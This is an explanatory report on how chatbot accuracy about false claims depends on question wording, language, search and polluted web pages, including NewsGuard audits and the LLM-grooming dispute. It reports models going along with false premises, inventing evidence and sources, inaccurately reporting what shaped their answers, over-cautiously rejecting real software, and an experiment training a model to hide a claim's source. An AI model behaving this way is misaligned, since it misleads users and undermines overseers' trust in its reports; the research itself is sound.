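Trusting memory over a page improves accuracy only if memory is right in more than half of such conflicts. That may be true of well-known history, but it is unlikely for last week's news. Most of these experiments create conflicts only by adding false pages, so a model that ignored everything it read would appear perfectly robust. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of their 13 models, could be too cautious, rejecting OpenClaw, which is real software, in 8 of 10 tests with no false pages. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, accepting invented add-ons for such software in 17 of 18 cases.

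## How the wording and language of a question change the answer

When users repeat a false claim in their questions, a chatbot has to detect the error before it can answer well. It can miss the error even when it learned the truth in training and doesn't search for information.

How often users bring false claims depends on what counts as a false claim. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) looked for harmful claims that circulate widely and estimated that only about 1 in 500 WildChat conversations had anything to do with misinformation. Ordinary mistakes are far more common. About a quarter of the questions in a set from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, described in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), rest on a false assumption.

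### One claim, five wordings

The Great Sphinx of Giza stands west of the Nile. A user who has read that it stands east of the river could ask neutrally whether that is true. The user could also ask a leading question, such as why the Egyptians built it on the east bank, or set a task, such as writing a briefing on the Sphinx's position east of the Nile. The user asks the model to check the claim only in the neutral version.

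*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested six models on about 13,000 claims, using five wordings. A reply counted as correct if it rejected a false claim or agreed with a true one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on and illustrates each wording with an example about the Sphinx.

| Wording | Right on false claims | Right on true claims |
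|---|---|---|
| Can you verify whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile? | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| I've heard that it is; can you tell me more? | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| It's widely accepted that it is; can you give further evidence? | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| I have credible sources; help me write an article confirming it. | 70.3% | 88.9% |
| Compile a report confirming it. | 58.8% | 91.4% |

As the wording became more insistent, Gemini rejected fewer false claims and accepted more true ones. It had become more likely to agree with any claim, not better at identifying true ones. Its overall accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 73.9%, so a single accuracy score for true and false claims would hide most of the harm.

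Reasoning helped somewhat. Without it, Gemini rejected only 45.3% of false claims under the most insistent wording. But Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 wrong replies from two open reasoning models and found made-up evidence in about 12% of them, nearly always in response to a writing task.

The writing tasks are a harsher test than the questions. A user might want a one-sided article for a debating exercise, so writing one doesn't necessarily mean the model treats the claim as true.

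### Questions that assume a falsehood

FalseQA, an older test of false premises, asks questions with crude errors, such as how many eyes the sun has. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, found that GPT-4o-mini answered 65.2% of the FalseQA questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3 69.5%. Both models scored about the same on MisFactQA, a new set in which questions can also contradict themselves or contain several errors.

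Wang and colleagues wrote four kinds of question from the same background facts to separate what a model doesn't know from the effect of the wording. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 75% right when the premises were true, 45% when the question contradicted itself, 25% when it contained several errors and 15% when it contained a single false premise. A contradiction is probably easier to notice than a plausible false premise because the evidence of the mistake is in the question.

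Reasoning step by step can make answers worse if the model starts from a false premise in the question. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on FalseQA from 43.8% to 31.1%. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's score on MisFactQA from 65.1% to 82.9% by splitting each question into separate claims, checking them and planning a correction before answering.

The way a question introduces the falsehood also matters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, another small model, on 25 facts in several framings. The model got 3 wrong when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise, and 18 wrong when the question presupposed it. For the Sphinx, the first framing would be roughly "The Sphinx is east of the Nile. How far is it from the river?" and the second "How far east of the Nile is the Sphinx?"

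Guo and colleagues tested models on more realistic questions from EchoMist, which includes 309 that people had asked chatbots and 222 from social media. One person asked how far to live from 5G towers to avoid radiation. On questions that took a false claim for granted, Llama 3.1 70B reinforced the claim in 57% of its replies, GPT-4 in 37.3% and OpenAI's o1 in 25.8%.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models go along with false claims. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 81.8% of multiple-choice questions about whether such claims were true, yet it still went along with many of them. Knowledge does help, since three open models handled false premises worse when they were less certain about the claim. On falsehoods from 2025, which mostly appeared after the models' training data ended, most models reinforced the claim in more than 70% of replies.

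Some models barely distinguish false premises from true ones, even when asked about them directly. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Qwen2.5-7B gave questions an average soundness rating of 0.93 when their premises were true and 0.84 when they were false. Models of similar size can also differ widely in how often they make up answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model built to run on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, compared with 26.4% for a Gemma model.

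### Requests that discourage corrections

Newer models are much better at correcting the false premise in a plain leading question. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, such as the claim that Tesla launched the Model S in 2008 (it was 2012). When the question came with no further context, GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 99.0%.

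The team then put the same false premises into routine requests, trying up to ten wordings for each. For example, a user might mention a thesis, ask for 50 words in LaTeX and add that no extra explanation is needed. GPT-5.1 accepted, at least once, 89.6% of the premises it had corrected before. The figure was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight models.

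Those figures overstate the risk in a single request, because one failure in ten tries was enough to count. In a separate experiment that measured the effect of each added phrase, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises when the request combined all the phrases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. A model with a 4% chance of failing on each of ten independent tries would fail at least once with probability

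$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%,$$

which is close to the 31.0% that Chen and colleagues found for Claude. The lower figure is the better guide to what happens when someone asks once.

Harmless-looking instructions accounted for much of the increase in accepted false premises. Averaged over six models, telling the model about the user's background raised full acceptance of false premises by only 0.4 percentage points. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, a mild instruction to stick to the task by 10.1, and everything together by 32.6. Lack of space can't be the whole reason, since Gemini 3 Flash accepted more false premises with a 3,000-word limit (39.5%) than with a 50-word limit (29.3%).

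Chen and colleagues argue that the models recognize the error but don't mention it. The best evidence is that the same model corrects the same premise in a plain question. They also found that Qwen3.5-9B assigned the false words about the same probability with and without the surrounding task. This is weaker evidence, because the two probabilities might be similar whether or not the model recognized the words as false.

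### When a stable answer breaks

A model that consistently answers a question correctly may still change its answer when the prompt contains misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 tries. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when told that other AI agents agreed on Palis.

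The drops were much smaller in the main tests, which drew on 2,000 questions and used four open models. Some prompts contained wrong answers from simulated agents, and others attributed a false claim to a friend, a blog or an academic paper. Some prompts added only true statements, but about the wrong person.

Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer would hold up better if the model also knew related facts. They scored each fact as

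$$S = p \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m},$$

where *p* is the share of tries in which the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>m</sub>* are the shares for *m* related questions. For the Sphinx, a related question might be which bank of the Nile Giza is on. A model that always got the main question right, but got four related ones right 100%, 100%, 50% and 25% of the time, would score 0.59.

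The score helped predict which answers would withstand misleading messages from other agents. Among questions that the Qwen3 model had answered with perfect consistency, accuracy after such messages was 82.4% for the 35% with the highest scores and 70.8% for the 35% with the lowest. Asking the model to reconsider its reply raised accuracy in the low-scoring group to 83.5%, while step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects across models. Even one simulated agent that gave the right answer made the model noticeably less likely to follow the others.

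Getting the same answer every time therefore doesn't show how well that answer will stand up to a misinformed user.

### Claims that lose their source

When a model accepts a false claim from a prompt, it often mentions that the claim came from the prompt, which at least warns the user. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to train models to stop doing this, so that safety researchers could test how a model behaves when it takes a false fact to be true. The main model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on documents that treated false facts as true. Each document came after a prompt that stated its false fact inside a special tag.

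The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on documents about 100 facts, and 86% after training on documents about 10,000. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8%.

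The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. They acknowledge that this could teach it to hide the source without changing what it treats as true. Ordinary chatbots don't get this training, but the experiment shows that a model can state a claim from its prompt as if it had learned it in training, so the tone of a false answer is poor evidence of its source.

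### The same question in another language

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models to judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Every model did best in English. Of the claims that models judged correctly in English, they got 15.7% wrong in other languages. Accuracy was the chance that a model scores a true claim above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The smallest Llama model scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic.

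Despite the Arabic result, the model had learned something useful. A simple classifier that read its internal activations could still separate true claims from false ones, with a score of 0.871. Across all models and languages, the average gap with English was 0.046. Ahmad and colleagues attribute slightly more than half of this gap to weaker information inside the model and the rest to a failure to use that information in the answer. They closed 75% of the gap by adjusting the activations to line up with the English ones, without changing any weights.

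Models also give different answers in different languages when they have to produce a fact themselves. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared four open models' answers between pairs of languages, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of answers in both. The average difference was 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Answers varied least for capital cities and most for people's occupations, where several answers can be right, so not every difference is an error.

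The language of a request also affects whether a model will write an article based on a false claim. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, asked models for articles based on 440 false claims. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o wrote the article 77% of the time in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. A shortage of training text can't be the only reason for such differences, because GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo, which had the least text of the eight languages, than in most of the others. These figures measure how often a model refuses, which depends partly on its safety training, so they are weak evidence of how it would answer a neutral question.

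Commercial chatbots' failure rates vary by language, and English doesn't always have the lowest. In NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), ten chatbots failed 55% of the time in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 43% in English and 34% in French. NewsGuard attributes the Russian and Chinese results to state-run media. But according to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), a failure can also be a reply that gives no answer, so the ranking may partly reflect how often the chatbots declined.

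Whether a chatbot refuses to answer can depend on the language of the question. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* describes a method for testing chatbots on Russian disinformation in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Euronews (2026) reported that Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer the questions in English. According to Samokhodskyi, it blamed Ukraine for starting the war and called the Bucha massacre staged when asked in Russian. The study's seven questions are too few to rank its six chatbots, but they are enough to show a difference this large.

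### Why language mixes the routes

Asking about the Sphinx in Arabic instead of English changes what the model draws on from its training. It can also change the tone of the answer, as Waight and colleagues found with questions about China in Chinese. If search is on, the language probably also changes the query and therefore the pages returned. An Arabic answer could then be worse because the model learned less in Arabic, failed to use what it had learned, or found worse pages.

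Khan and colleagues found that checking claims against retrieved pages cut the number of false articles by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions. They attribute this to unequal access to good sources.

The wording of a question can also change which sources a chatbot cites. ISD, a British think tank, tested four chatbots in five languages with neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war in Ukraine. The Insider reported that ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for manipulative wordings as for neutral ones. A leading question can therefore affect an answer both by suggesting a falsehood and by bringing in pages that support it. False answers didn't necessarily triple, though, because a chatbot can cite a source to dispute it.

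### What a reported error rate measures

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16.0% of false claims when Sathyanathan and colleagues asked neutrally, and 41.2% when they demanded a report. Both figures describe the same model and the same claims. If a tester uses the demanding wording for a share *s* of prompts and the neutral one for the rest, the reported rate will be

$$16.0\% + 25.2\% \times s.$$

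A test in which a third of the prompts are demands would yield 24.4%. Public audits also combine wordings. NewsGuard, for example, has used a mix of neutral, leading and "malign actor" prompts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*.

The same formula shows how a degraded information environment could cause more errors without changing the model. Suppose hoaxes made users more insistent, so that demands rose from 5% to 15% of their prompts about false claims. The error rate would rise from 17.3% to 19.8%, but a test with fixed wording would show no change.

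A comparison between a cleaner and a dirtier information environment therefore needs to use the same wordings and languages in both, and to report results separately for each wording and language. It also needs to include questions with true premises, not only false ones.

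## What audits of public chatbots show

Audits test finished chatbots from outside, usually with search switched on. They can measure how often a chatbot gives false answers to a set of questions, but they can rarely show whether training, search or the question's wording caused the errors.

### How NewsGuard runs its monitor

The best-known series of audits is NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. For each round, NewsGuard picks 10 claims from its own catalog of falsehoods spreading online, on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs. Analysts give each chatbot three prompts per claim. They ask about the claim neutrally, ask for details as if it were true, and try to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Each round yields 30 replies per chatbot, for a total of 300 when NewsGuard tests 10 chatbots and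 330 when it tests 11.

A reply counts as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as a non-response if it avoids the question, and as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even when it also urges caution.

*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that the false claim repeated by the most chatbots in June 2025 was that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown military aid to Iran. The claim began with a screenshot from a flight-tracking site. The site and the airline both said none of the airline's planes had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed such a delivery, and six said it did. Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au had both run the story, and NewsGuard gives News.com.au its top trust score of 100. A chatbot that relied only on highly rated sources could therefore have made the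 same mistake.

NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, often before reliable outlets have checked them, so its rates reflect chatbots at their most vulnerable. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the third kind of prompt on the grounds that propagandists and people with an agenda use chatbots too. They do, but a chatbot that writes propaganda on request hasn't misled the person who asked for it. The headline rate combines this problem with the more worrying one of misinforming someone who wants the truth.

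### When chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. According to NewsGuard, this happened because the chatbots had started searching the web and treated unreliable pages as credible.

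NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the average "fail rate", the share of replies that were false, had doubled, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Only 69% of replies in August 2024 gave an answer, however, and the share of answers that were false rose much less, from 26% to 35%. Correct debunks also became more common, rising from 51% to 65% of replies. A broader fail rate in the same release, which counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%.

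Non-responses fell by 31 points, while falsehoods rose by 17 and debunks by 14. The chatbots could have produced these totals without getting worse at the questions they already answered, if the questions they used to decline were harder.

Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a debunk earns 1 point and a false answer loses *L* points, the chatbots scored 51 − 18*L* in August 2024 and 65 − 35*L* in August 2025. The later score is higher only if *L* is below 0.82, so the 2024 results were better if a false answer does at least as much harm as a debunk does good. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that searching the web and declining less often also made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts.

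Other rounds make the trend less clear. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that in the monitor's first round, 90 of 300 replies repeated a false claim and 88 were non-responses. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the results for July 2025.

| Round | False | No answer | Debunked | False, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
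| First round, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

If NewsGuard had published its anniversary report a month earlier, the headline figure would have risen only from 18% to 20%. Between the first round and August 2025, the share of false answers fell from 42% to 35%.

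In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The public page for the monitor's May 2026 edition gives no overall rate.

### Why ten claims are too few

The rate swung from 28% to 20% to 35% within three months in 2025, probably too fast for changes in the chatbots to explain. The simplest alternative is that the claims were harder to debunk in some months than in others.

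If the 330 replies in a round were independent, a rate of 28% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But they aren't independent, because all 33 replies about a claim depend on how convincing that claim is and how much has been written about it. The standard error (SE), which measures how much the rate would typically vary by chance, is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{w^2}{n}},$$

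where *K* is the number of claims, *n* is the number of replies, *s* is the standard deviation of the error rates for individual claims, and *w* is the remaining variation between replies about the same claim. Grading more replies shrinks only the second term.

If *s* is 20 percentage points, the first term alone gives a standard error of 6.3 points with ten claims, or a margin of about 12 points either way, however many chatbots NewsGuard tests. The margin for a difference between two rounds is then about 17.5 points. The rise from 18% to 35% was 17 points, just inside that margin, so a different choice of claims could explain it. Halving the margin would take 40 claims per round.

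The 20-point figure is an assumption, but it is consistent with the observed variation. The five rounds in the table and the January 2026 round have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, nearly the same as the predicted 6.3. The series therefore can't reliably detect a change of the size NewsGuard reported, though something may still have changed between rounds.

Rankings of individual chatbots are even less reliable. The Decoder reported that Claude had the lowest error rate in August 2025, at 10%, and Gemini the next lowest, at 16.67%. Each was given 30 prompts, so Claude gave three wrong replies and Gemini gave five. The change in Perplexity's results is larger and harder to dismiss, since it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

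### The same claims in English and Mandarin

Comparisons are more reliable when both sides are tested on the same claims. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a July 2026 NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of English replies and 33% of Mandarin replies. These figures exclude prompts designed to produce misinformation, so they are closer to what an ordinary user would get.

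Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin than in English, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. When asked neutrally in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of one. When asked in Mandarin, it said the petition existed and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. ChatGPT had the best combined score, with falsehoods in 13% of replies, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had the worst, with 40%.

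Across both languages, the chatbots repeated 35% of the falsehoods about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is probably because international media give Taiwan's local news little coverage, so Chinese state media dominate the search results. But the two rates come from different sets of five claims, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing monthly rounds.

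The method section lists Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2 among the systems tested, though both were long out of date by July 2026. Either the list is wrong or the results for Google and xAI don't describe their best models.

### How chatbots compare with search engines

A user who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, which draws on the same polluted web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* compared the two in mid-July 2026, with NewsGuard's help. The test used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. One of the latter was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

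NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with any AI summaries at the top of the Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo results. A reply counted as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the error, analyzed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

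The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time, and all six caught the false premise about the monastery. In one reply that didn't meet it, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Six paragraphs in, Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation.

To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's reply as a failure only if it never challenged the false story. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. On this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. However, Google showed a summary for all but three queries and Bing for fewer than half, so their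 summaries covered different sets of queries.

The test's scoring was lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passed if it returned one accurate link, even if a user would have clicked on a different one, and a chatbot's reply did not count as a complete failure if it included a late caveat.

The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Their advantage therefore probably came from how they used the pages, such as comparing them and checking where a claim came from, rather than from finding better ones. Claude was a partial exception, because state-aligned sources appeared more often in its replies that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded, though this could also happen if the hardest stories had fewer good sources.

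Google rejected the method, arguing that many of the replies counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection is mainly about grading, and NPR reported complete failures separately, which partly addresses it. The second is correct, but it concerns how often people ask such questions, not how well the chatbots answer them.

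Guo and colleagues estimate that 1 in 500 chatbot conversations involves misinformation. If chatbots mishandle a quarter of those, the problem affects roughly one conversation in 2,000. The true figure could be higher now, especially when a hoax is in the news. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes.

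Google said it had updated some of the answers, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft. A later test with the same questions would therefore overstate any general improvement.

### Grooming or data voids

The sharpest dispute about these audits concerns "LLM grooming", publishing false text so that language models will learn it in training or find it through search. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, published in March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) accused the Pravda network of doing this successfully. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using its three kinds of prompt for each claim, which produced 450 replies. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the replies, debunked them in 48% and gave a non-response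 in 18% (infoDOCKET, 2025).

Seven of the ten chatbots cited specific articles from the network, evidently after finding them through search. This is the best evidence for NewsGuard's case. The one-third figure is weaker evidence because the network mostly recycles claims from other sources, and a chatbot could have learned them there.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a test in April 2025 and got a very different result. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 replies (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network.

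Three of the questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 replies to them linked to the network. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14 links. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon-run laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 links. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when they encounter a data void. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

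They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its coding rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Their own questions and data are public.

Differences in design help explain the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation and another third assumed the claim was true, while Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots, some of which were among the worst performers in its later rounds.

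Timing could also matter, because Alyukov and colleagues tested the chatbots weeks after NewsGuard had publicly debunked the claims in five of their questions. Chatbots also did better in NewsGuard's own tests over the same spring. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (NewsGuard, 2025) reported that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-responses as failures. The March figure on that measure was 52%.

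Neither side's evidence rules out the other's explanation. A search engine normally ranks established news sites above the Pravda network whenever they have covered a subject, so even a successful campaign would mostly show up in data voids. Both theories therefore predict the lack of links on well-covered subjects. Alyukov and colleagues wrote five questions to match stories found only on Pravda sites, so it isn't surprising that chatbots answering them found those sites.

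Riddle, a publication about Russia, similarly argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets these data voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some data voids even if it doesn't target them.

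The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the network, which neither audit tested. The network caused the harm if a chatbot asked about the Armenian laboratories would otherwise have said that it found no evidence, but it made little difference if the chatbot would have found the same story on another pro-Kremlin site.

### Citing a source and repeating its claims

A count of links to propaganda sites is a poor measure of how much false information a chatbot repeats. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini never linked to the Pravda network, yet its 13.5% error rate works out to 14 of the 21 false replies. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links. Only four of all the replies with links supported the false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the network as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which gives it more credibility than it deserves.

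Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) found the same mismatch in an older audit, *Stochastic lies*. In October 2023, they asked three chatbots 28 questions about the war in Ukraine, four times each. Fewer than 1% of Perplexity's references were to sources tied directly to the Kremlin, but 36% of its replies didn't fully match the answers that three experts had agreed on. One possible reason is that a chatbot can pick up a false claim from a reputable article that quotes the claim to debunk it. Some of those replies may not have been wrong, since one question asked for the number of Russian soldiers killed, on which there was no consensus.

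*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), ISD's test of four chatbots on the war, measured only citations. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the 300 replies, from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for malicious ones. These sources included state broadcasters such as RT and sites tied to Russian intelligence. Only two links led to the Pravda network, so the network may be a small part of a larger problem.

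The subject of a question also affected the results. Grok cited state-attributed sources in 40% of its replies about Ukrainian military recruitment and in none about refugees or war crimes. Gaps in reliable coverage could explain this, as Maristany de las Casas suggests, but ISD didn't measure how much each subject had. ISD also says that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

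ChatGPT cited, in three languages, an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Such citations continued into 2026. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that chatbots including Gemini had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, in one case for a story claiming that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers in meat products.

When a reply cites a false page, the page may not be the cause of the error. The model could have learned the claim in training and then found a page to support it. NPR describes research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI summaries.

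### Scarce sources and new fact-checks

If data voids cause errors, chatbots should make more of them on stories with few reliable sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper described by NPR that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This is some of the most direct audit evidence that a worse information environment is correlated with worse answers. It does not establish the cause, because stories that few journalists cover may also be harder to verify, and a subject with little reliable coverage gives a model little to learn from in training as well as little to find through search.

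A better test would follow a single claim as its coverage improves. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has been doing this since February 2026. It asks ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check, then asks the same question again after publication. The main planned change is that by the second round, the web contains a correction.

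In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 from before it published the relevant fact-check and six from after. A single recorded error can cover several chatbots. Some models had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, and some had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. All of them corrected their answers after the fact-checks were published. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected two other errors.

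Five of the six later entries are errors that at least one model repeated despite the fact-check. The sixth is a new error from Grok, which had first made up a remark by New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. After the fact-check, Grok left out the remark but generated the false statement that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Most of the entries also concern pictures and videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images themselves, so some errors may have occurred because the models couldn't access the images, rather than because of the text they drew on.

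OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of their consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Two of the three Gemini models were older, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made errors. Google said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show what answers users would have received earlier.

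The test has no comparison group of claims that weren't fact-checked. Other news outlets may have corrected the same stories in the meantime, and the companies may have updated their systems. But when a chatbot changed its answer within days and cited the new article, search is the most likely cause, because developers don't normally retrain a model that quickly. When an answer stayed wrong, Full Fact's results don't show whether the search missed the article or the model found it and kept its original answer.

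## How to tell the effects of training, search and wording apart

In August 2026, researchers at Imperial College London asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on March 1.

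*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) presents this as a failure to use available evidence, but the reply alone doesn't show what caused the error. Luna had probably learned in training that Chriss ran the company, its search returned an old page that named Chriss, and the question named Chriss too. Any of these could have led to the wrong answer.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen kinds of error in the search route alone, and early errors often cause later ones. In one example, software split a document in the wrong place, so the model never received the sentence with the answer. In another, the search found a court record with the right prison sentence, but a second ranking step placed it too low to reach the model. The list leaves out faults in the documents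 themselves, so it doesn't cover false pages.

Asking the chatbot what it relied on doesn't reliably show what influenced its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to name any information their reply depended on. The models' reports of whether the suggestion had mattered were 50–66% accurate, averaged over cases where it had and hadn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

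Zhou and colleagues tested whether a suggestion had influenced the model's answer by removing the suggestion and asking the question again four times. They counted it as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in the four tries without it. The same test can be run on a claim in a prompt or on a retrieved page, but running it on a training document requires retraining the model.

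The answer format a test requires is part of its wording. Walters and colleagues required most replies to end with a fixed line, such as "ACCURATE" or "CANNOT VERIFY", to make grading easier. In a preplanned check, requiring that line lowered Luna's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

### Switching search on and off

A tester can ask each question twice, once with search on and once with it off. *Look It Up* (2025) did this and counted the answers that search corrected, left unchanged or made wrong. Search corrected more answers than it made wrong for every model, and it seldom turned a right answer into a wrong one. Counting changes in both directions is useful because many of them can cancel out in the total.

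With search off, a wrong answer must come from the weights or the wording. But comparing scores with search on and off doesn't measure the harm done by polluted pages, because switching search off removes good pages along with bad ones. In the *MIRAGE* experiment, GPT-5-mini scored 28 points lower with half-false passages than with true ones, but only 16 points lower than without search, so the comparison would have missed 12 points of the harm.

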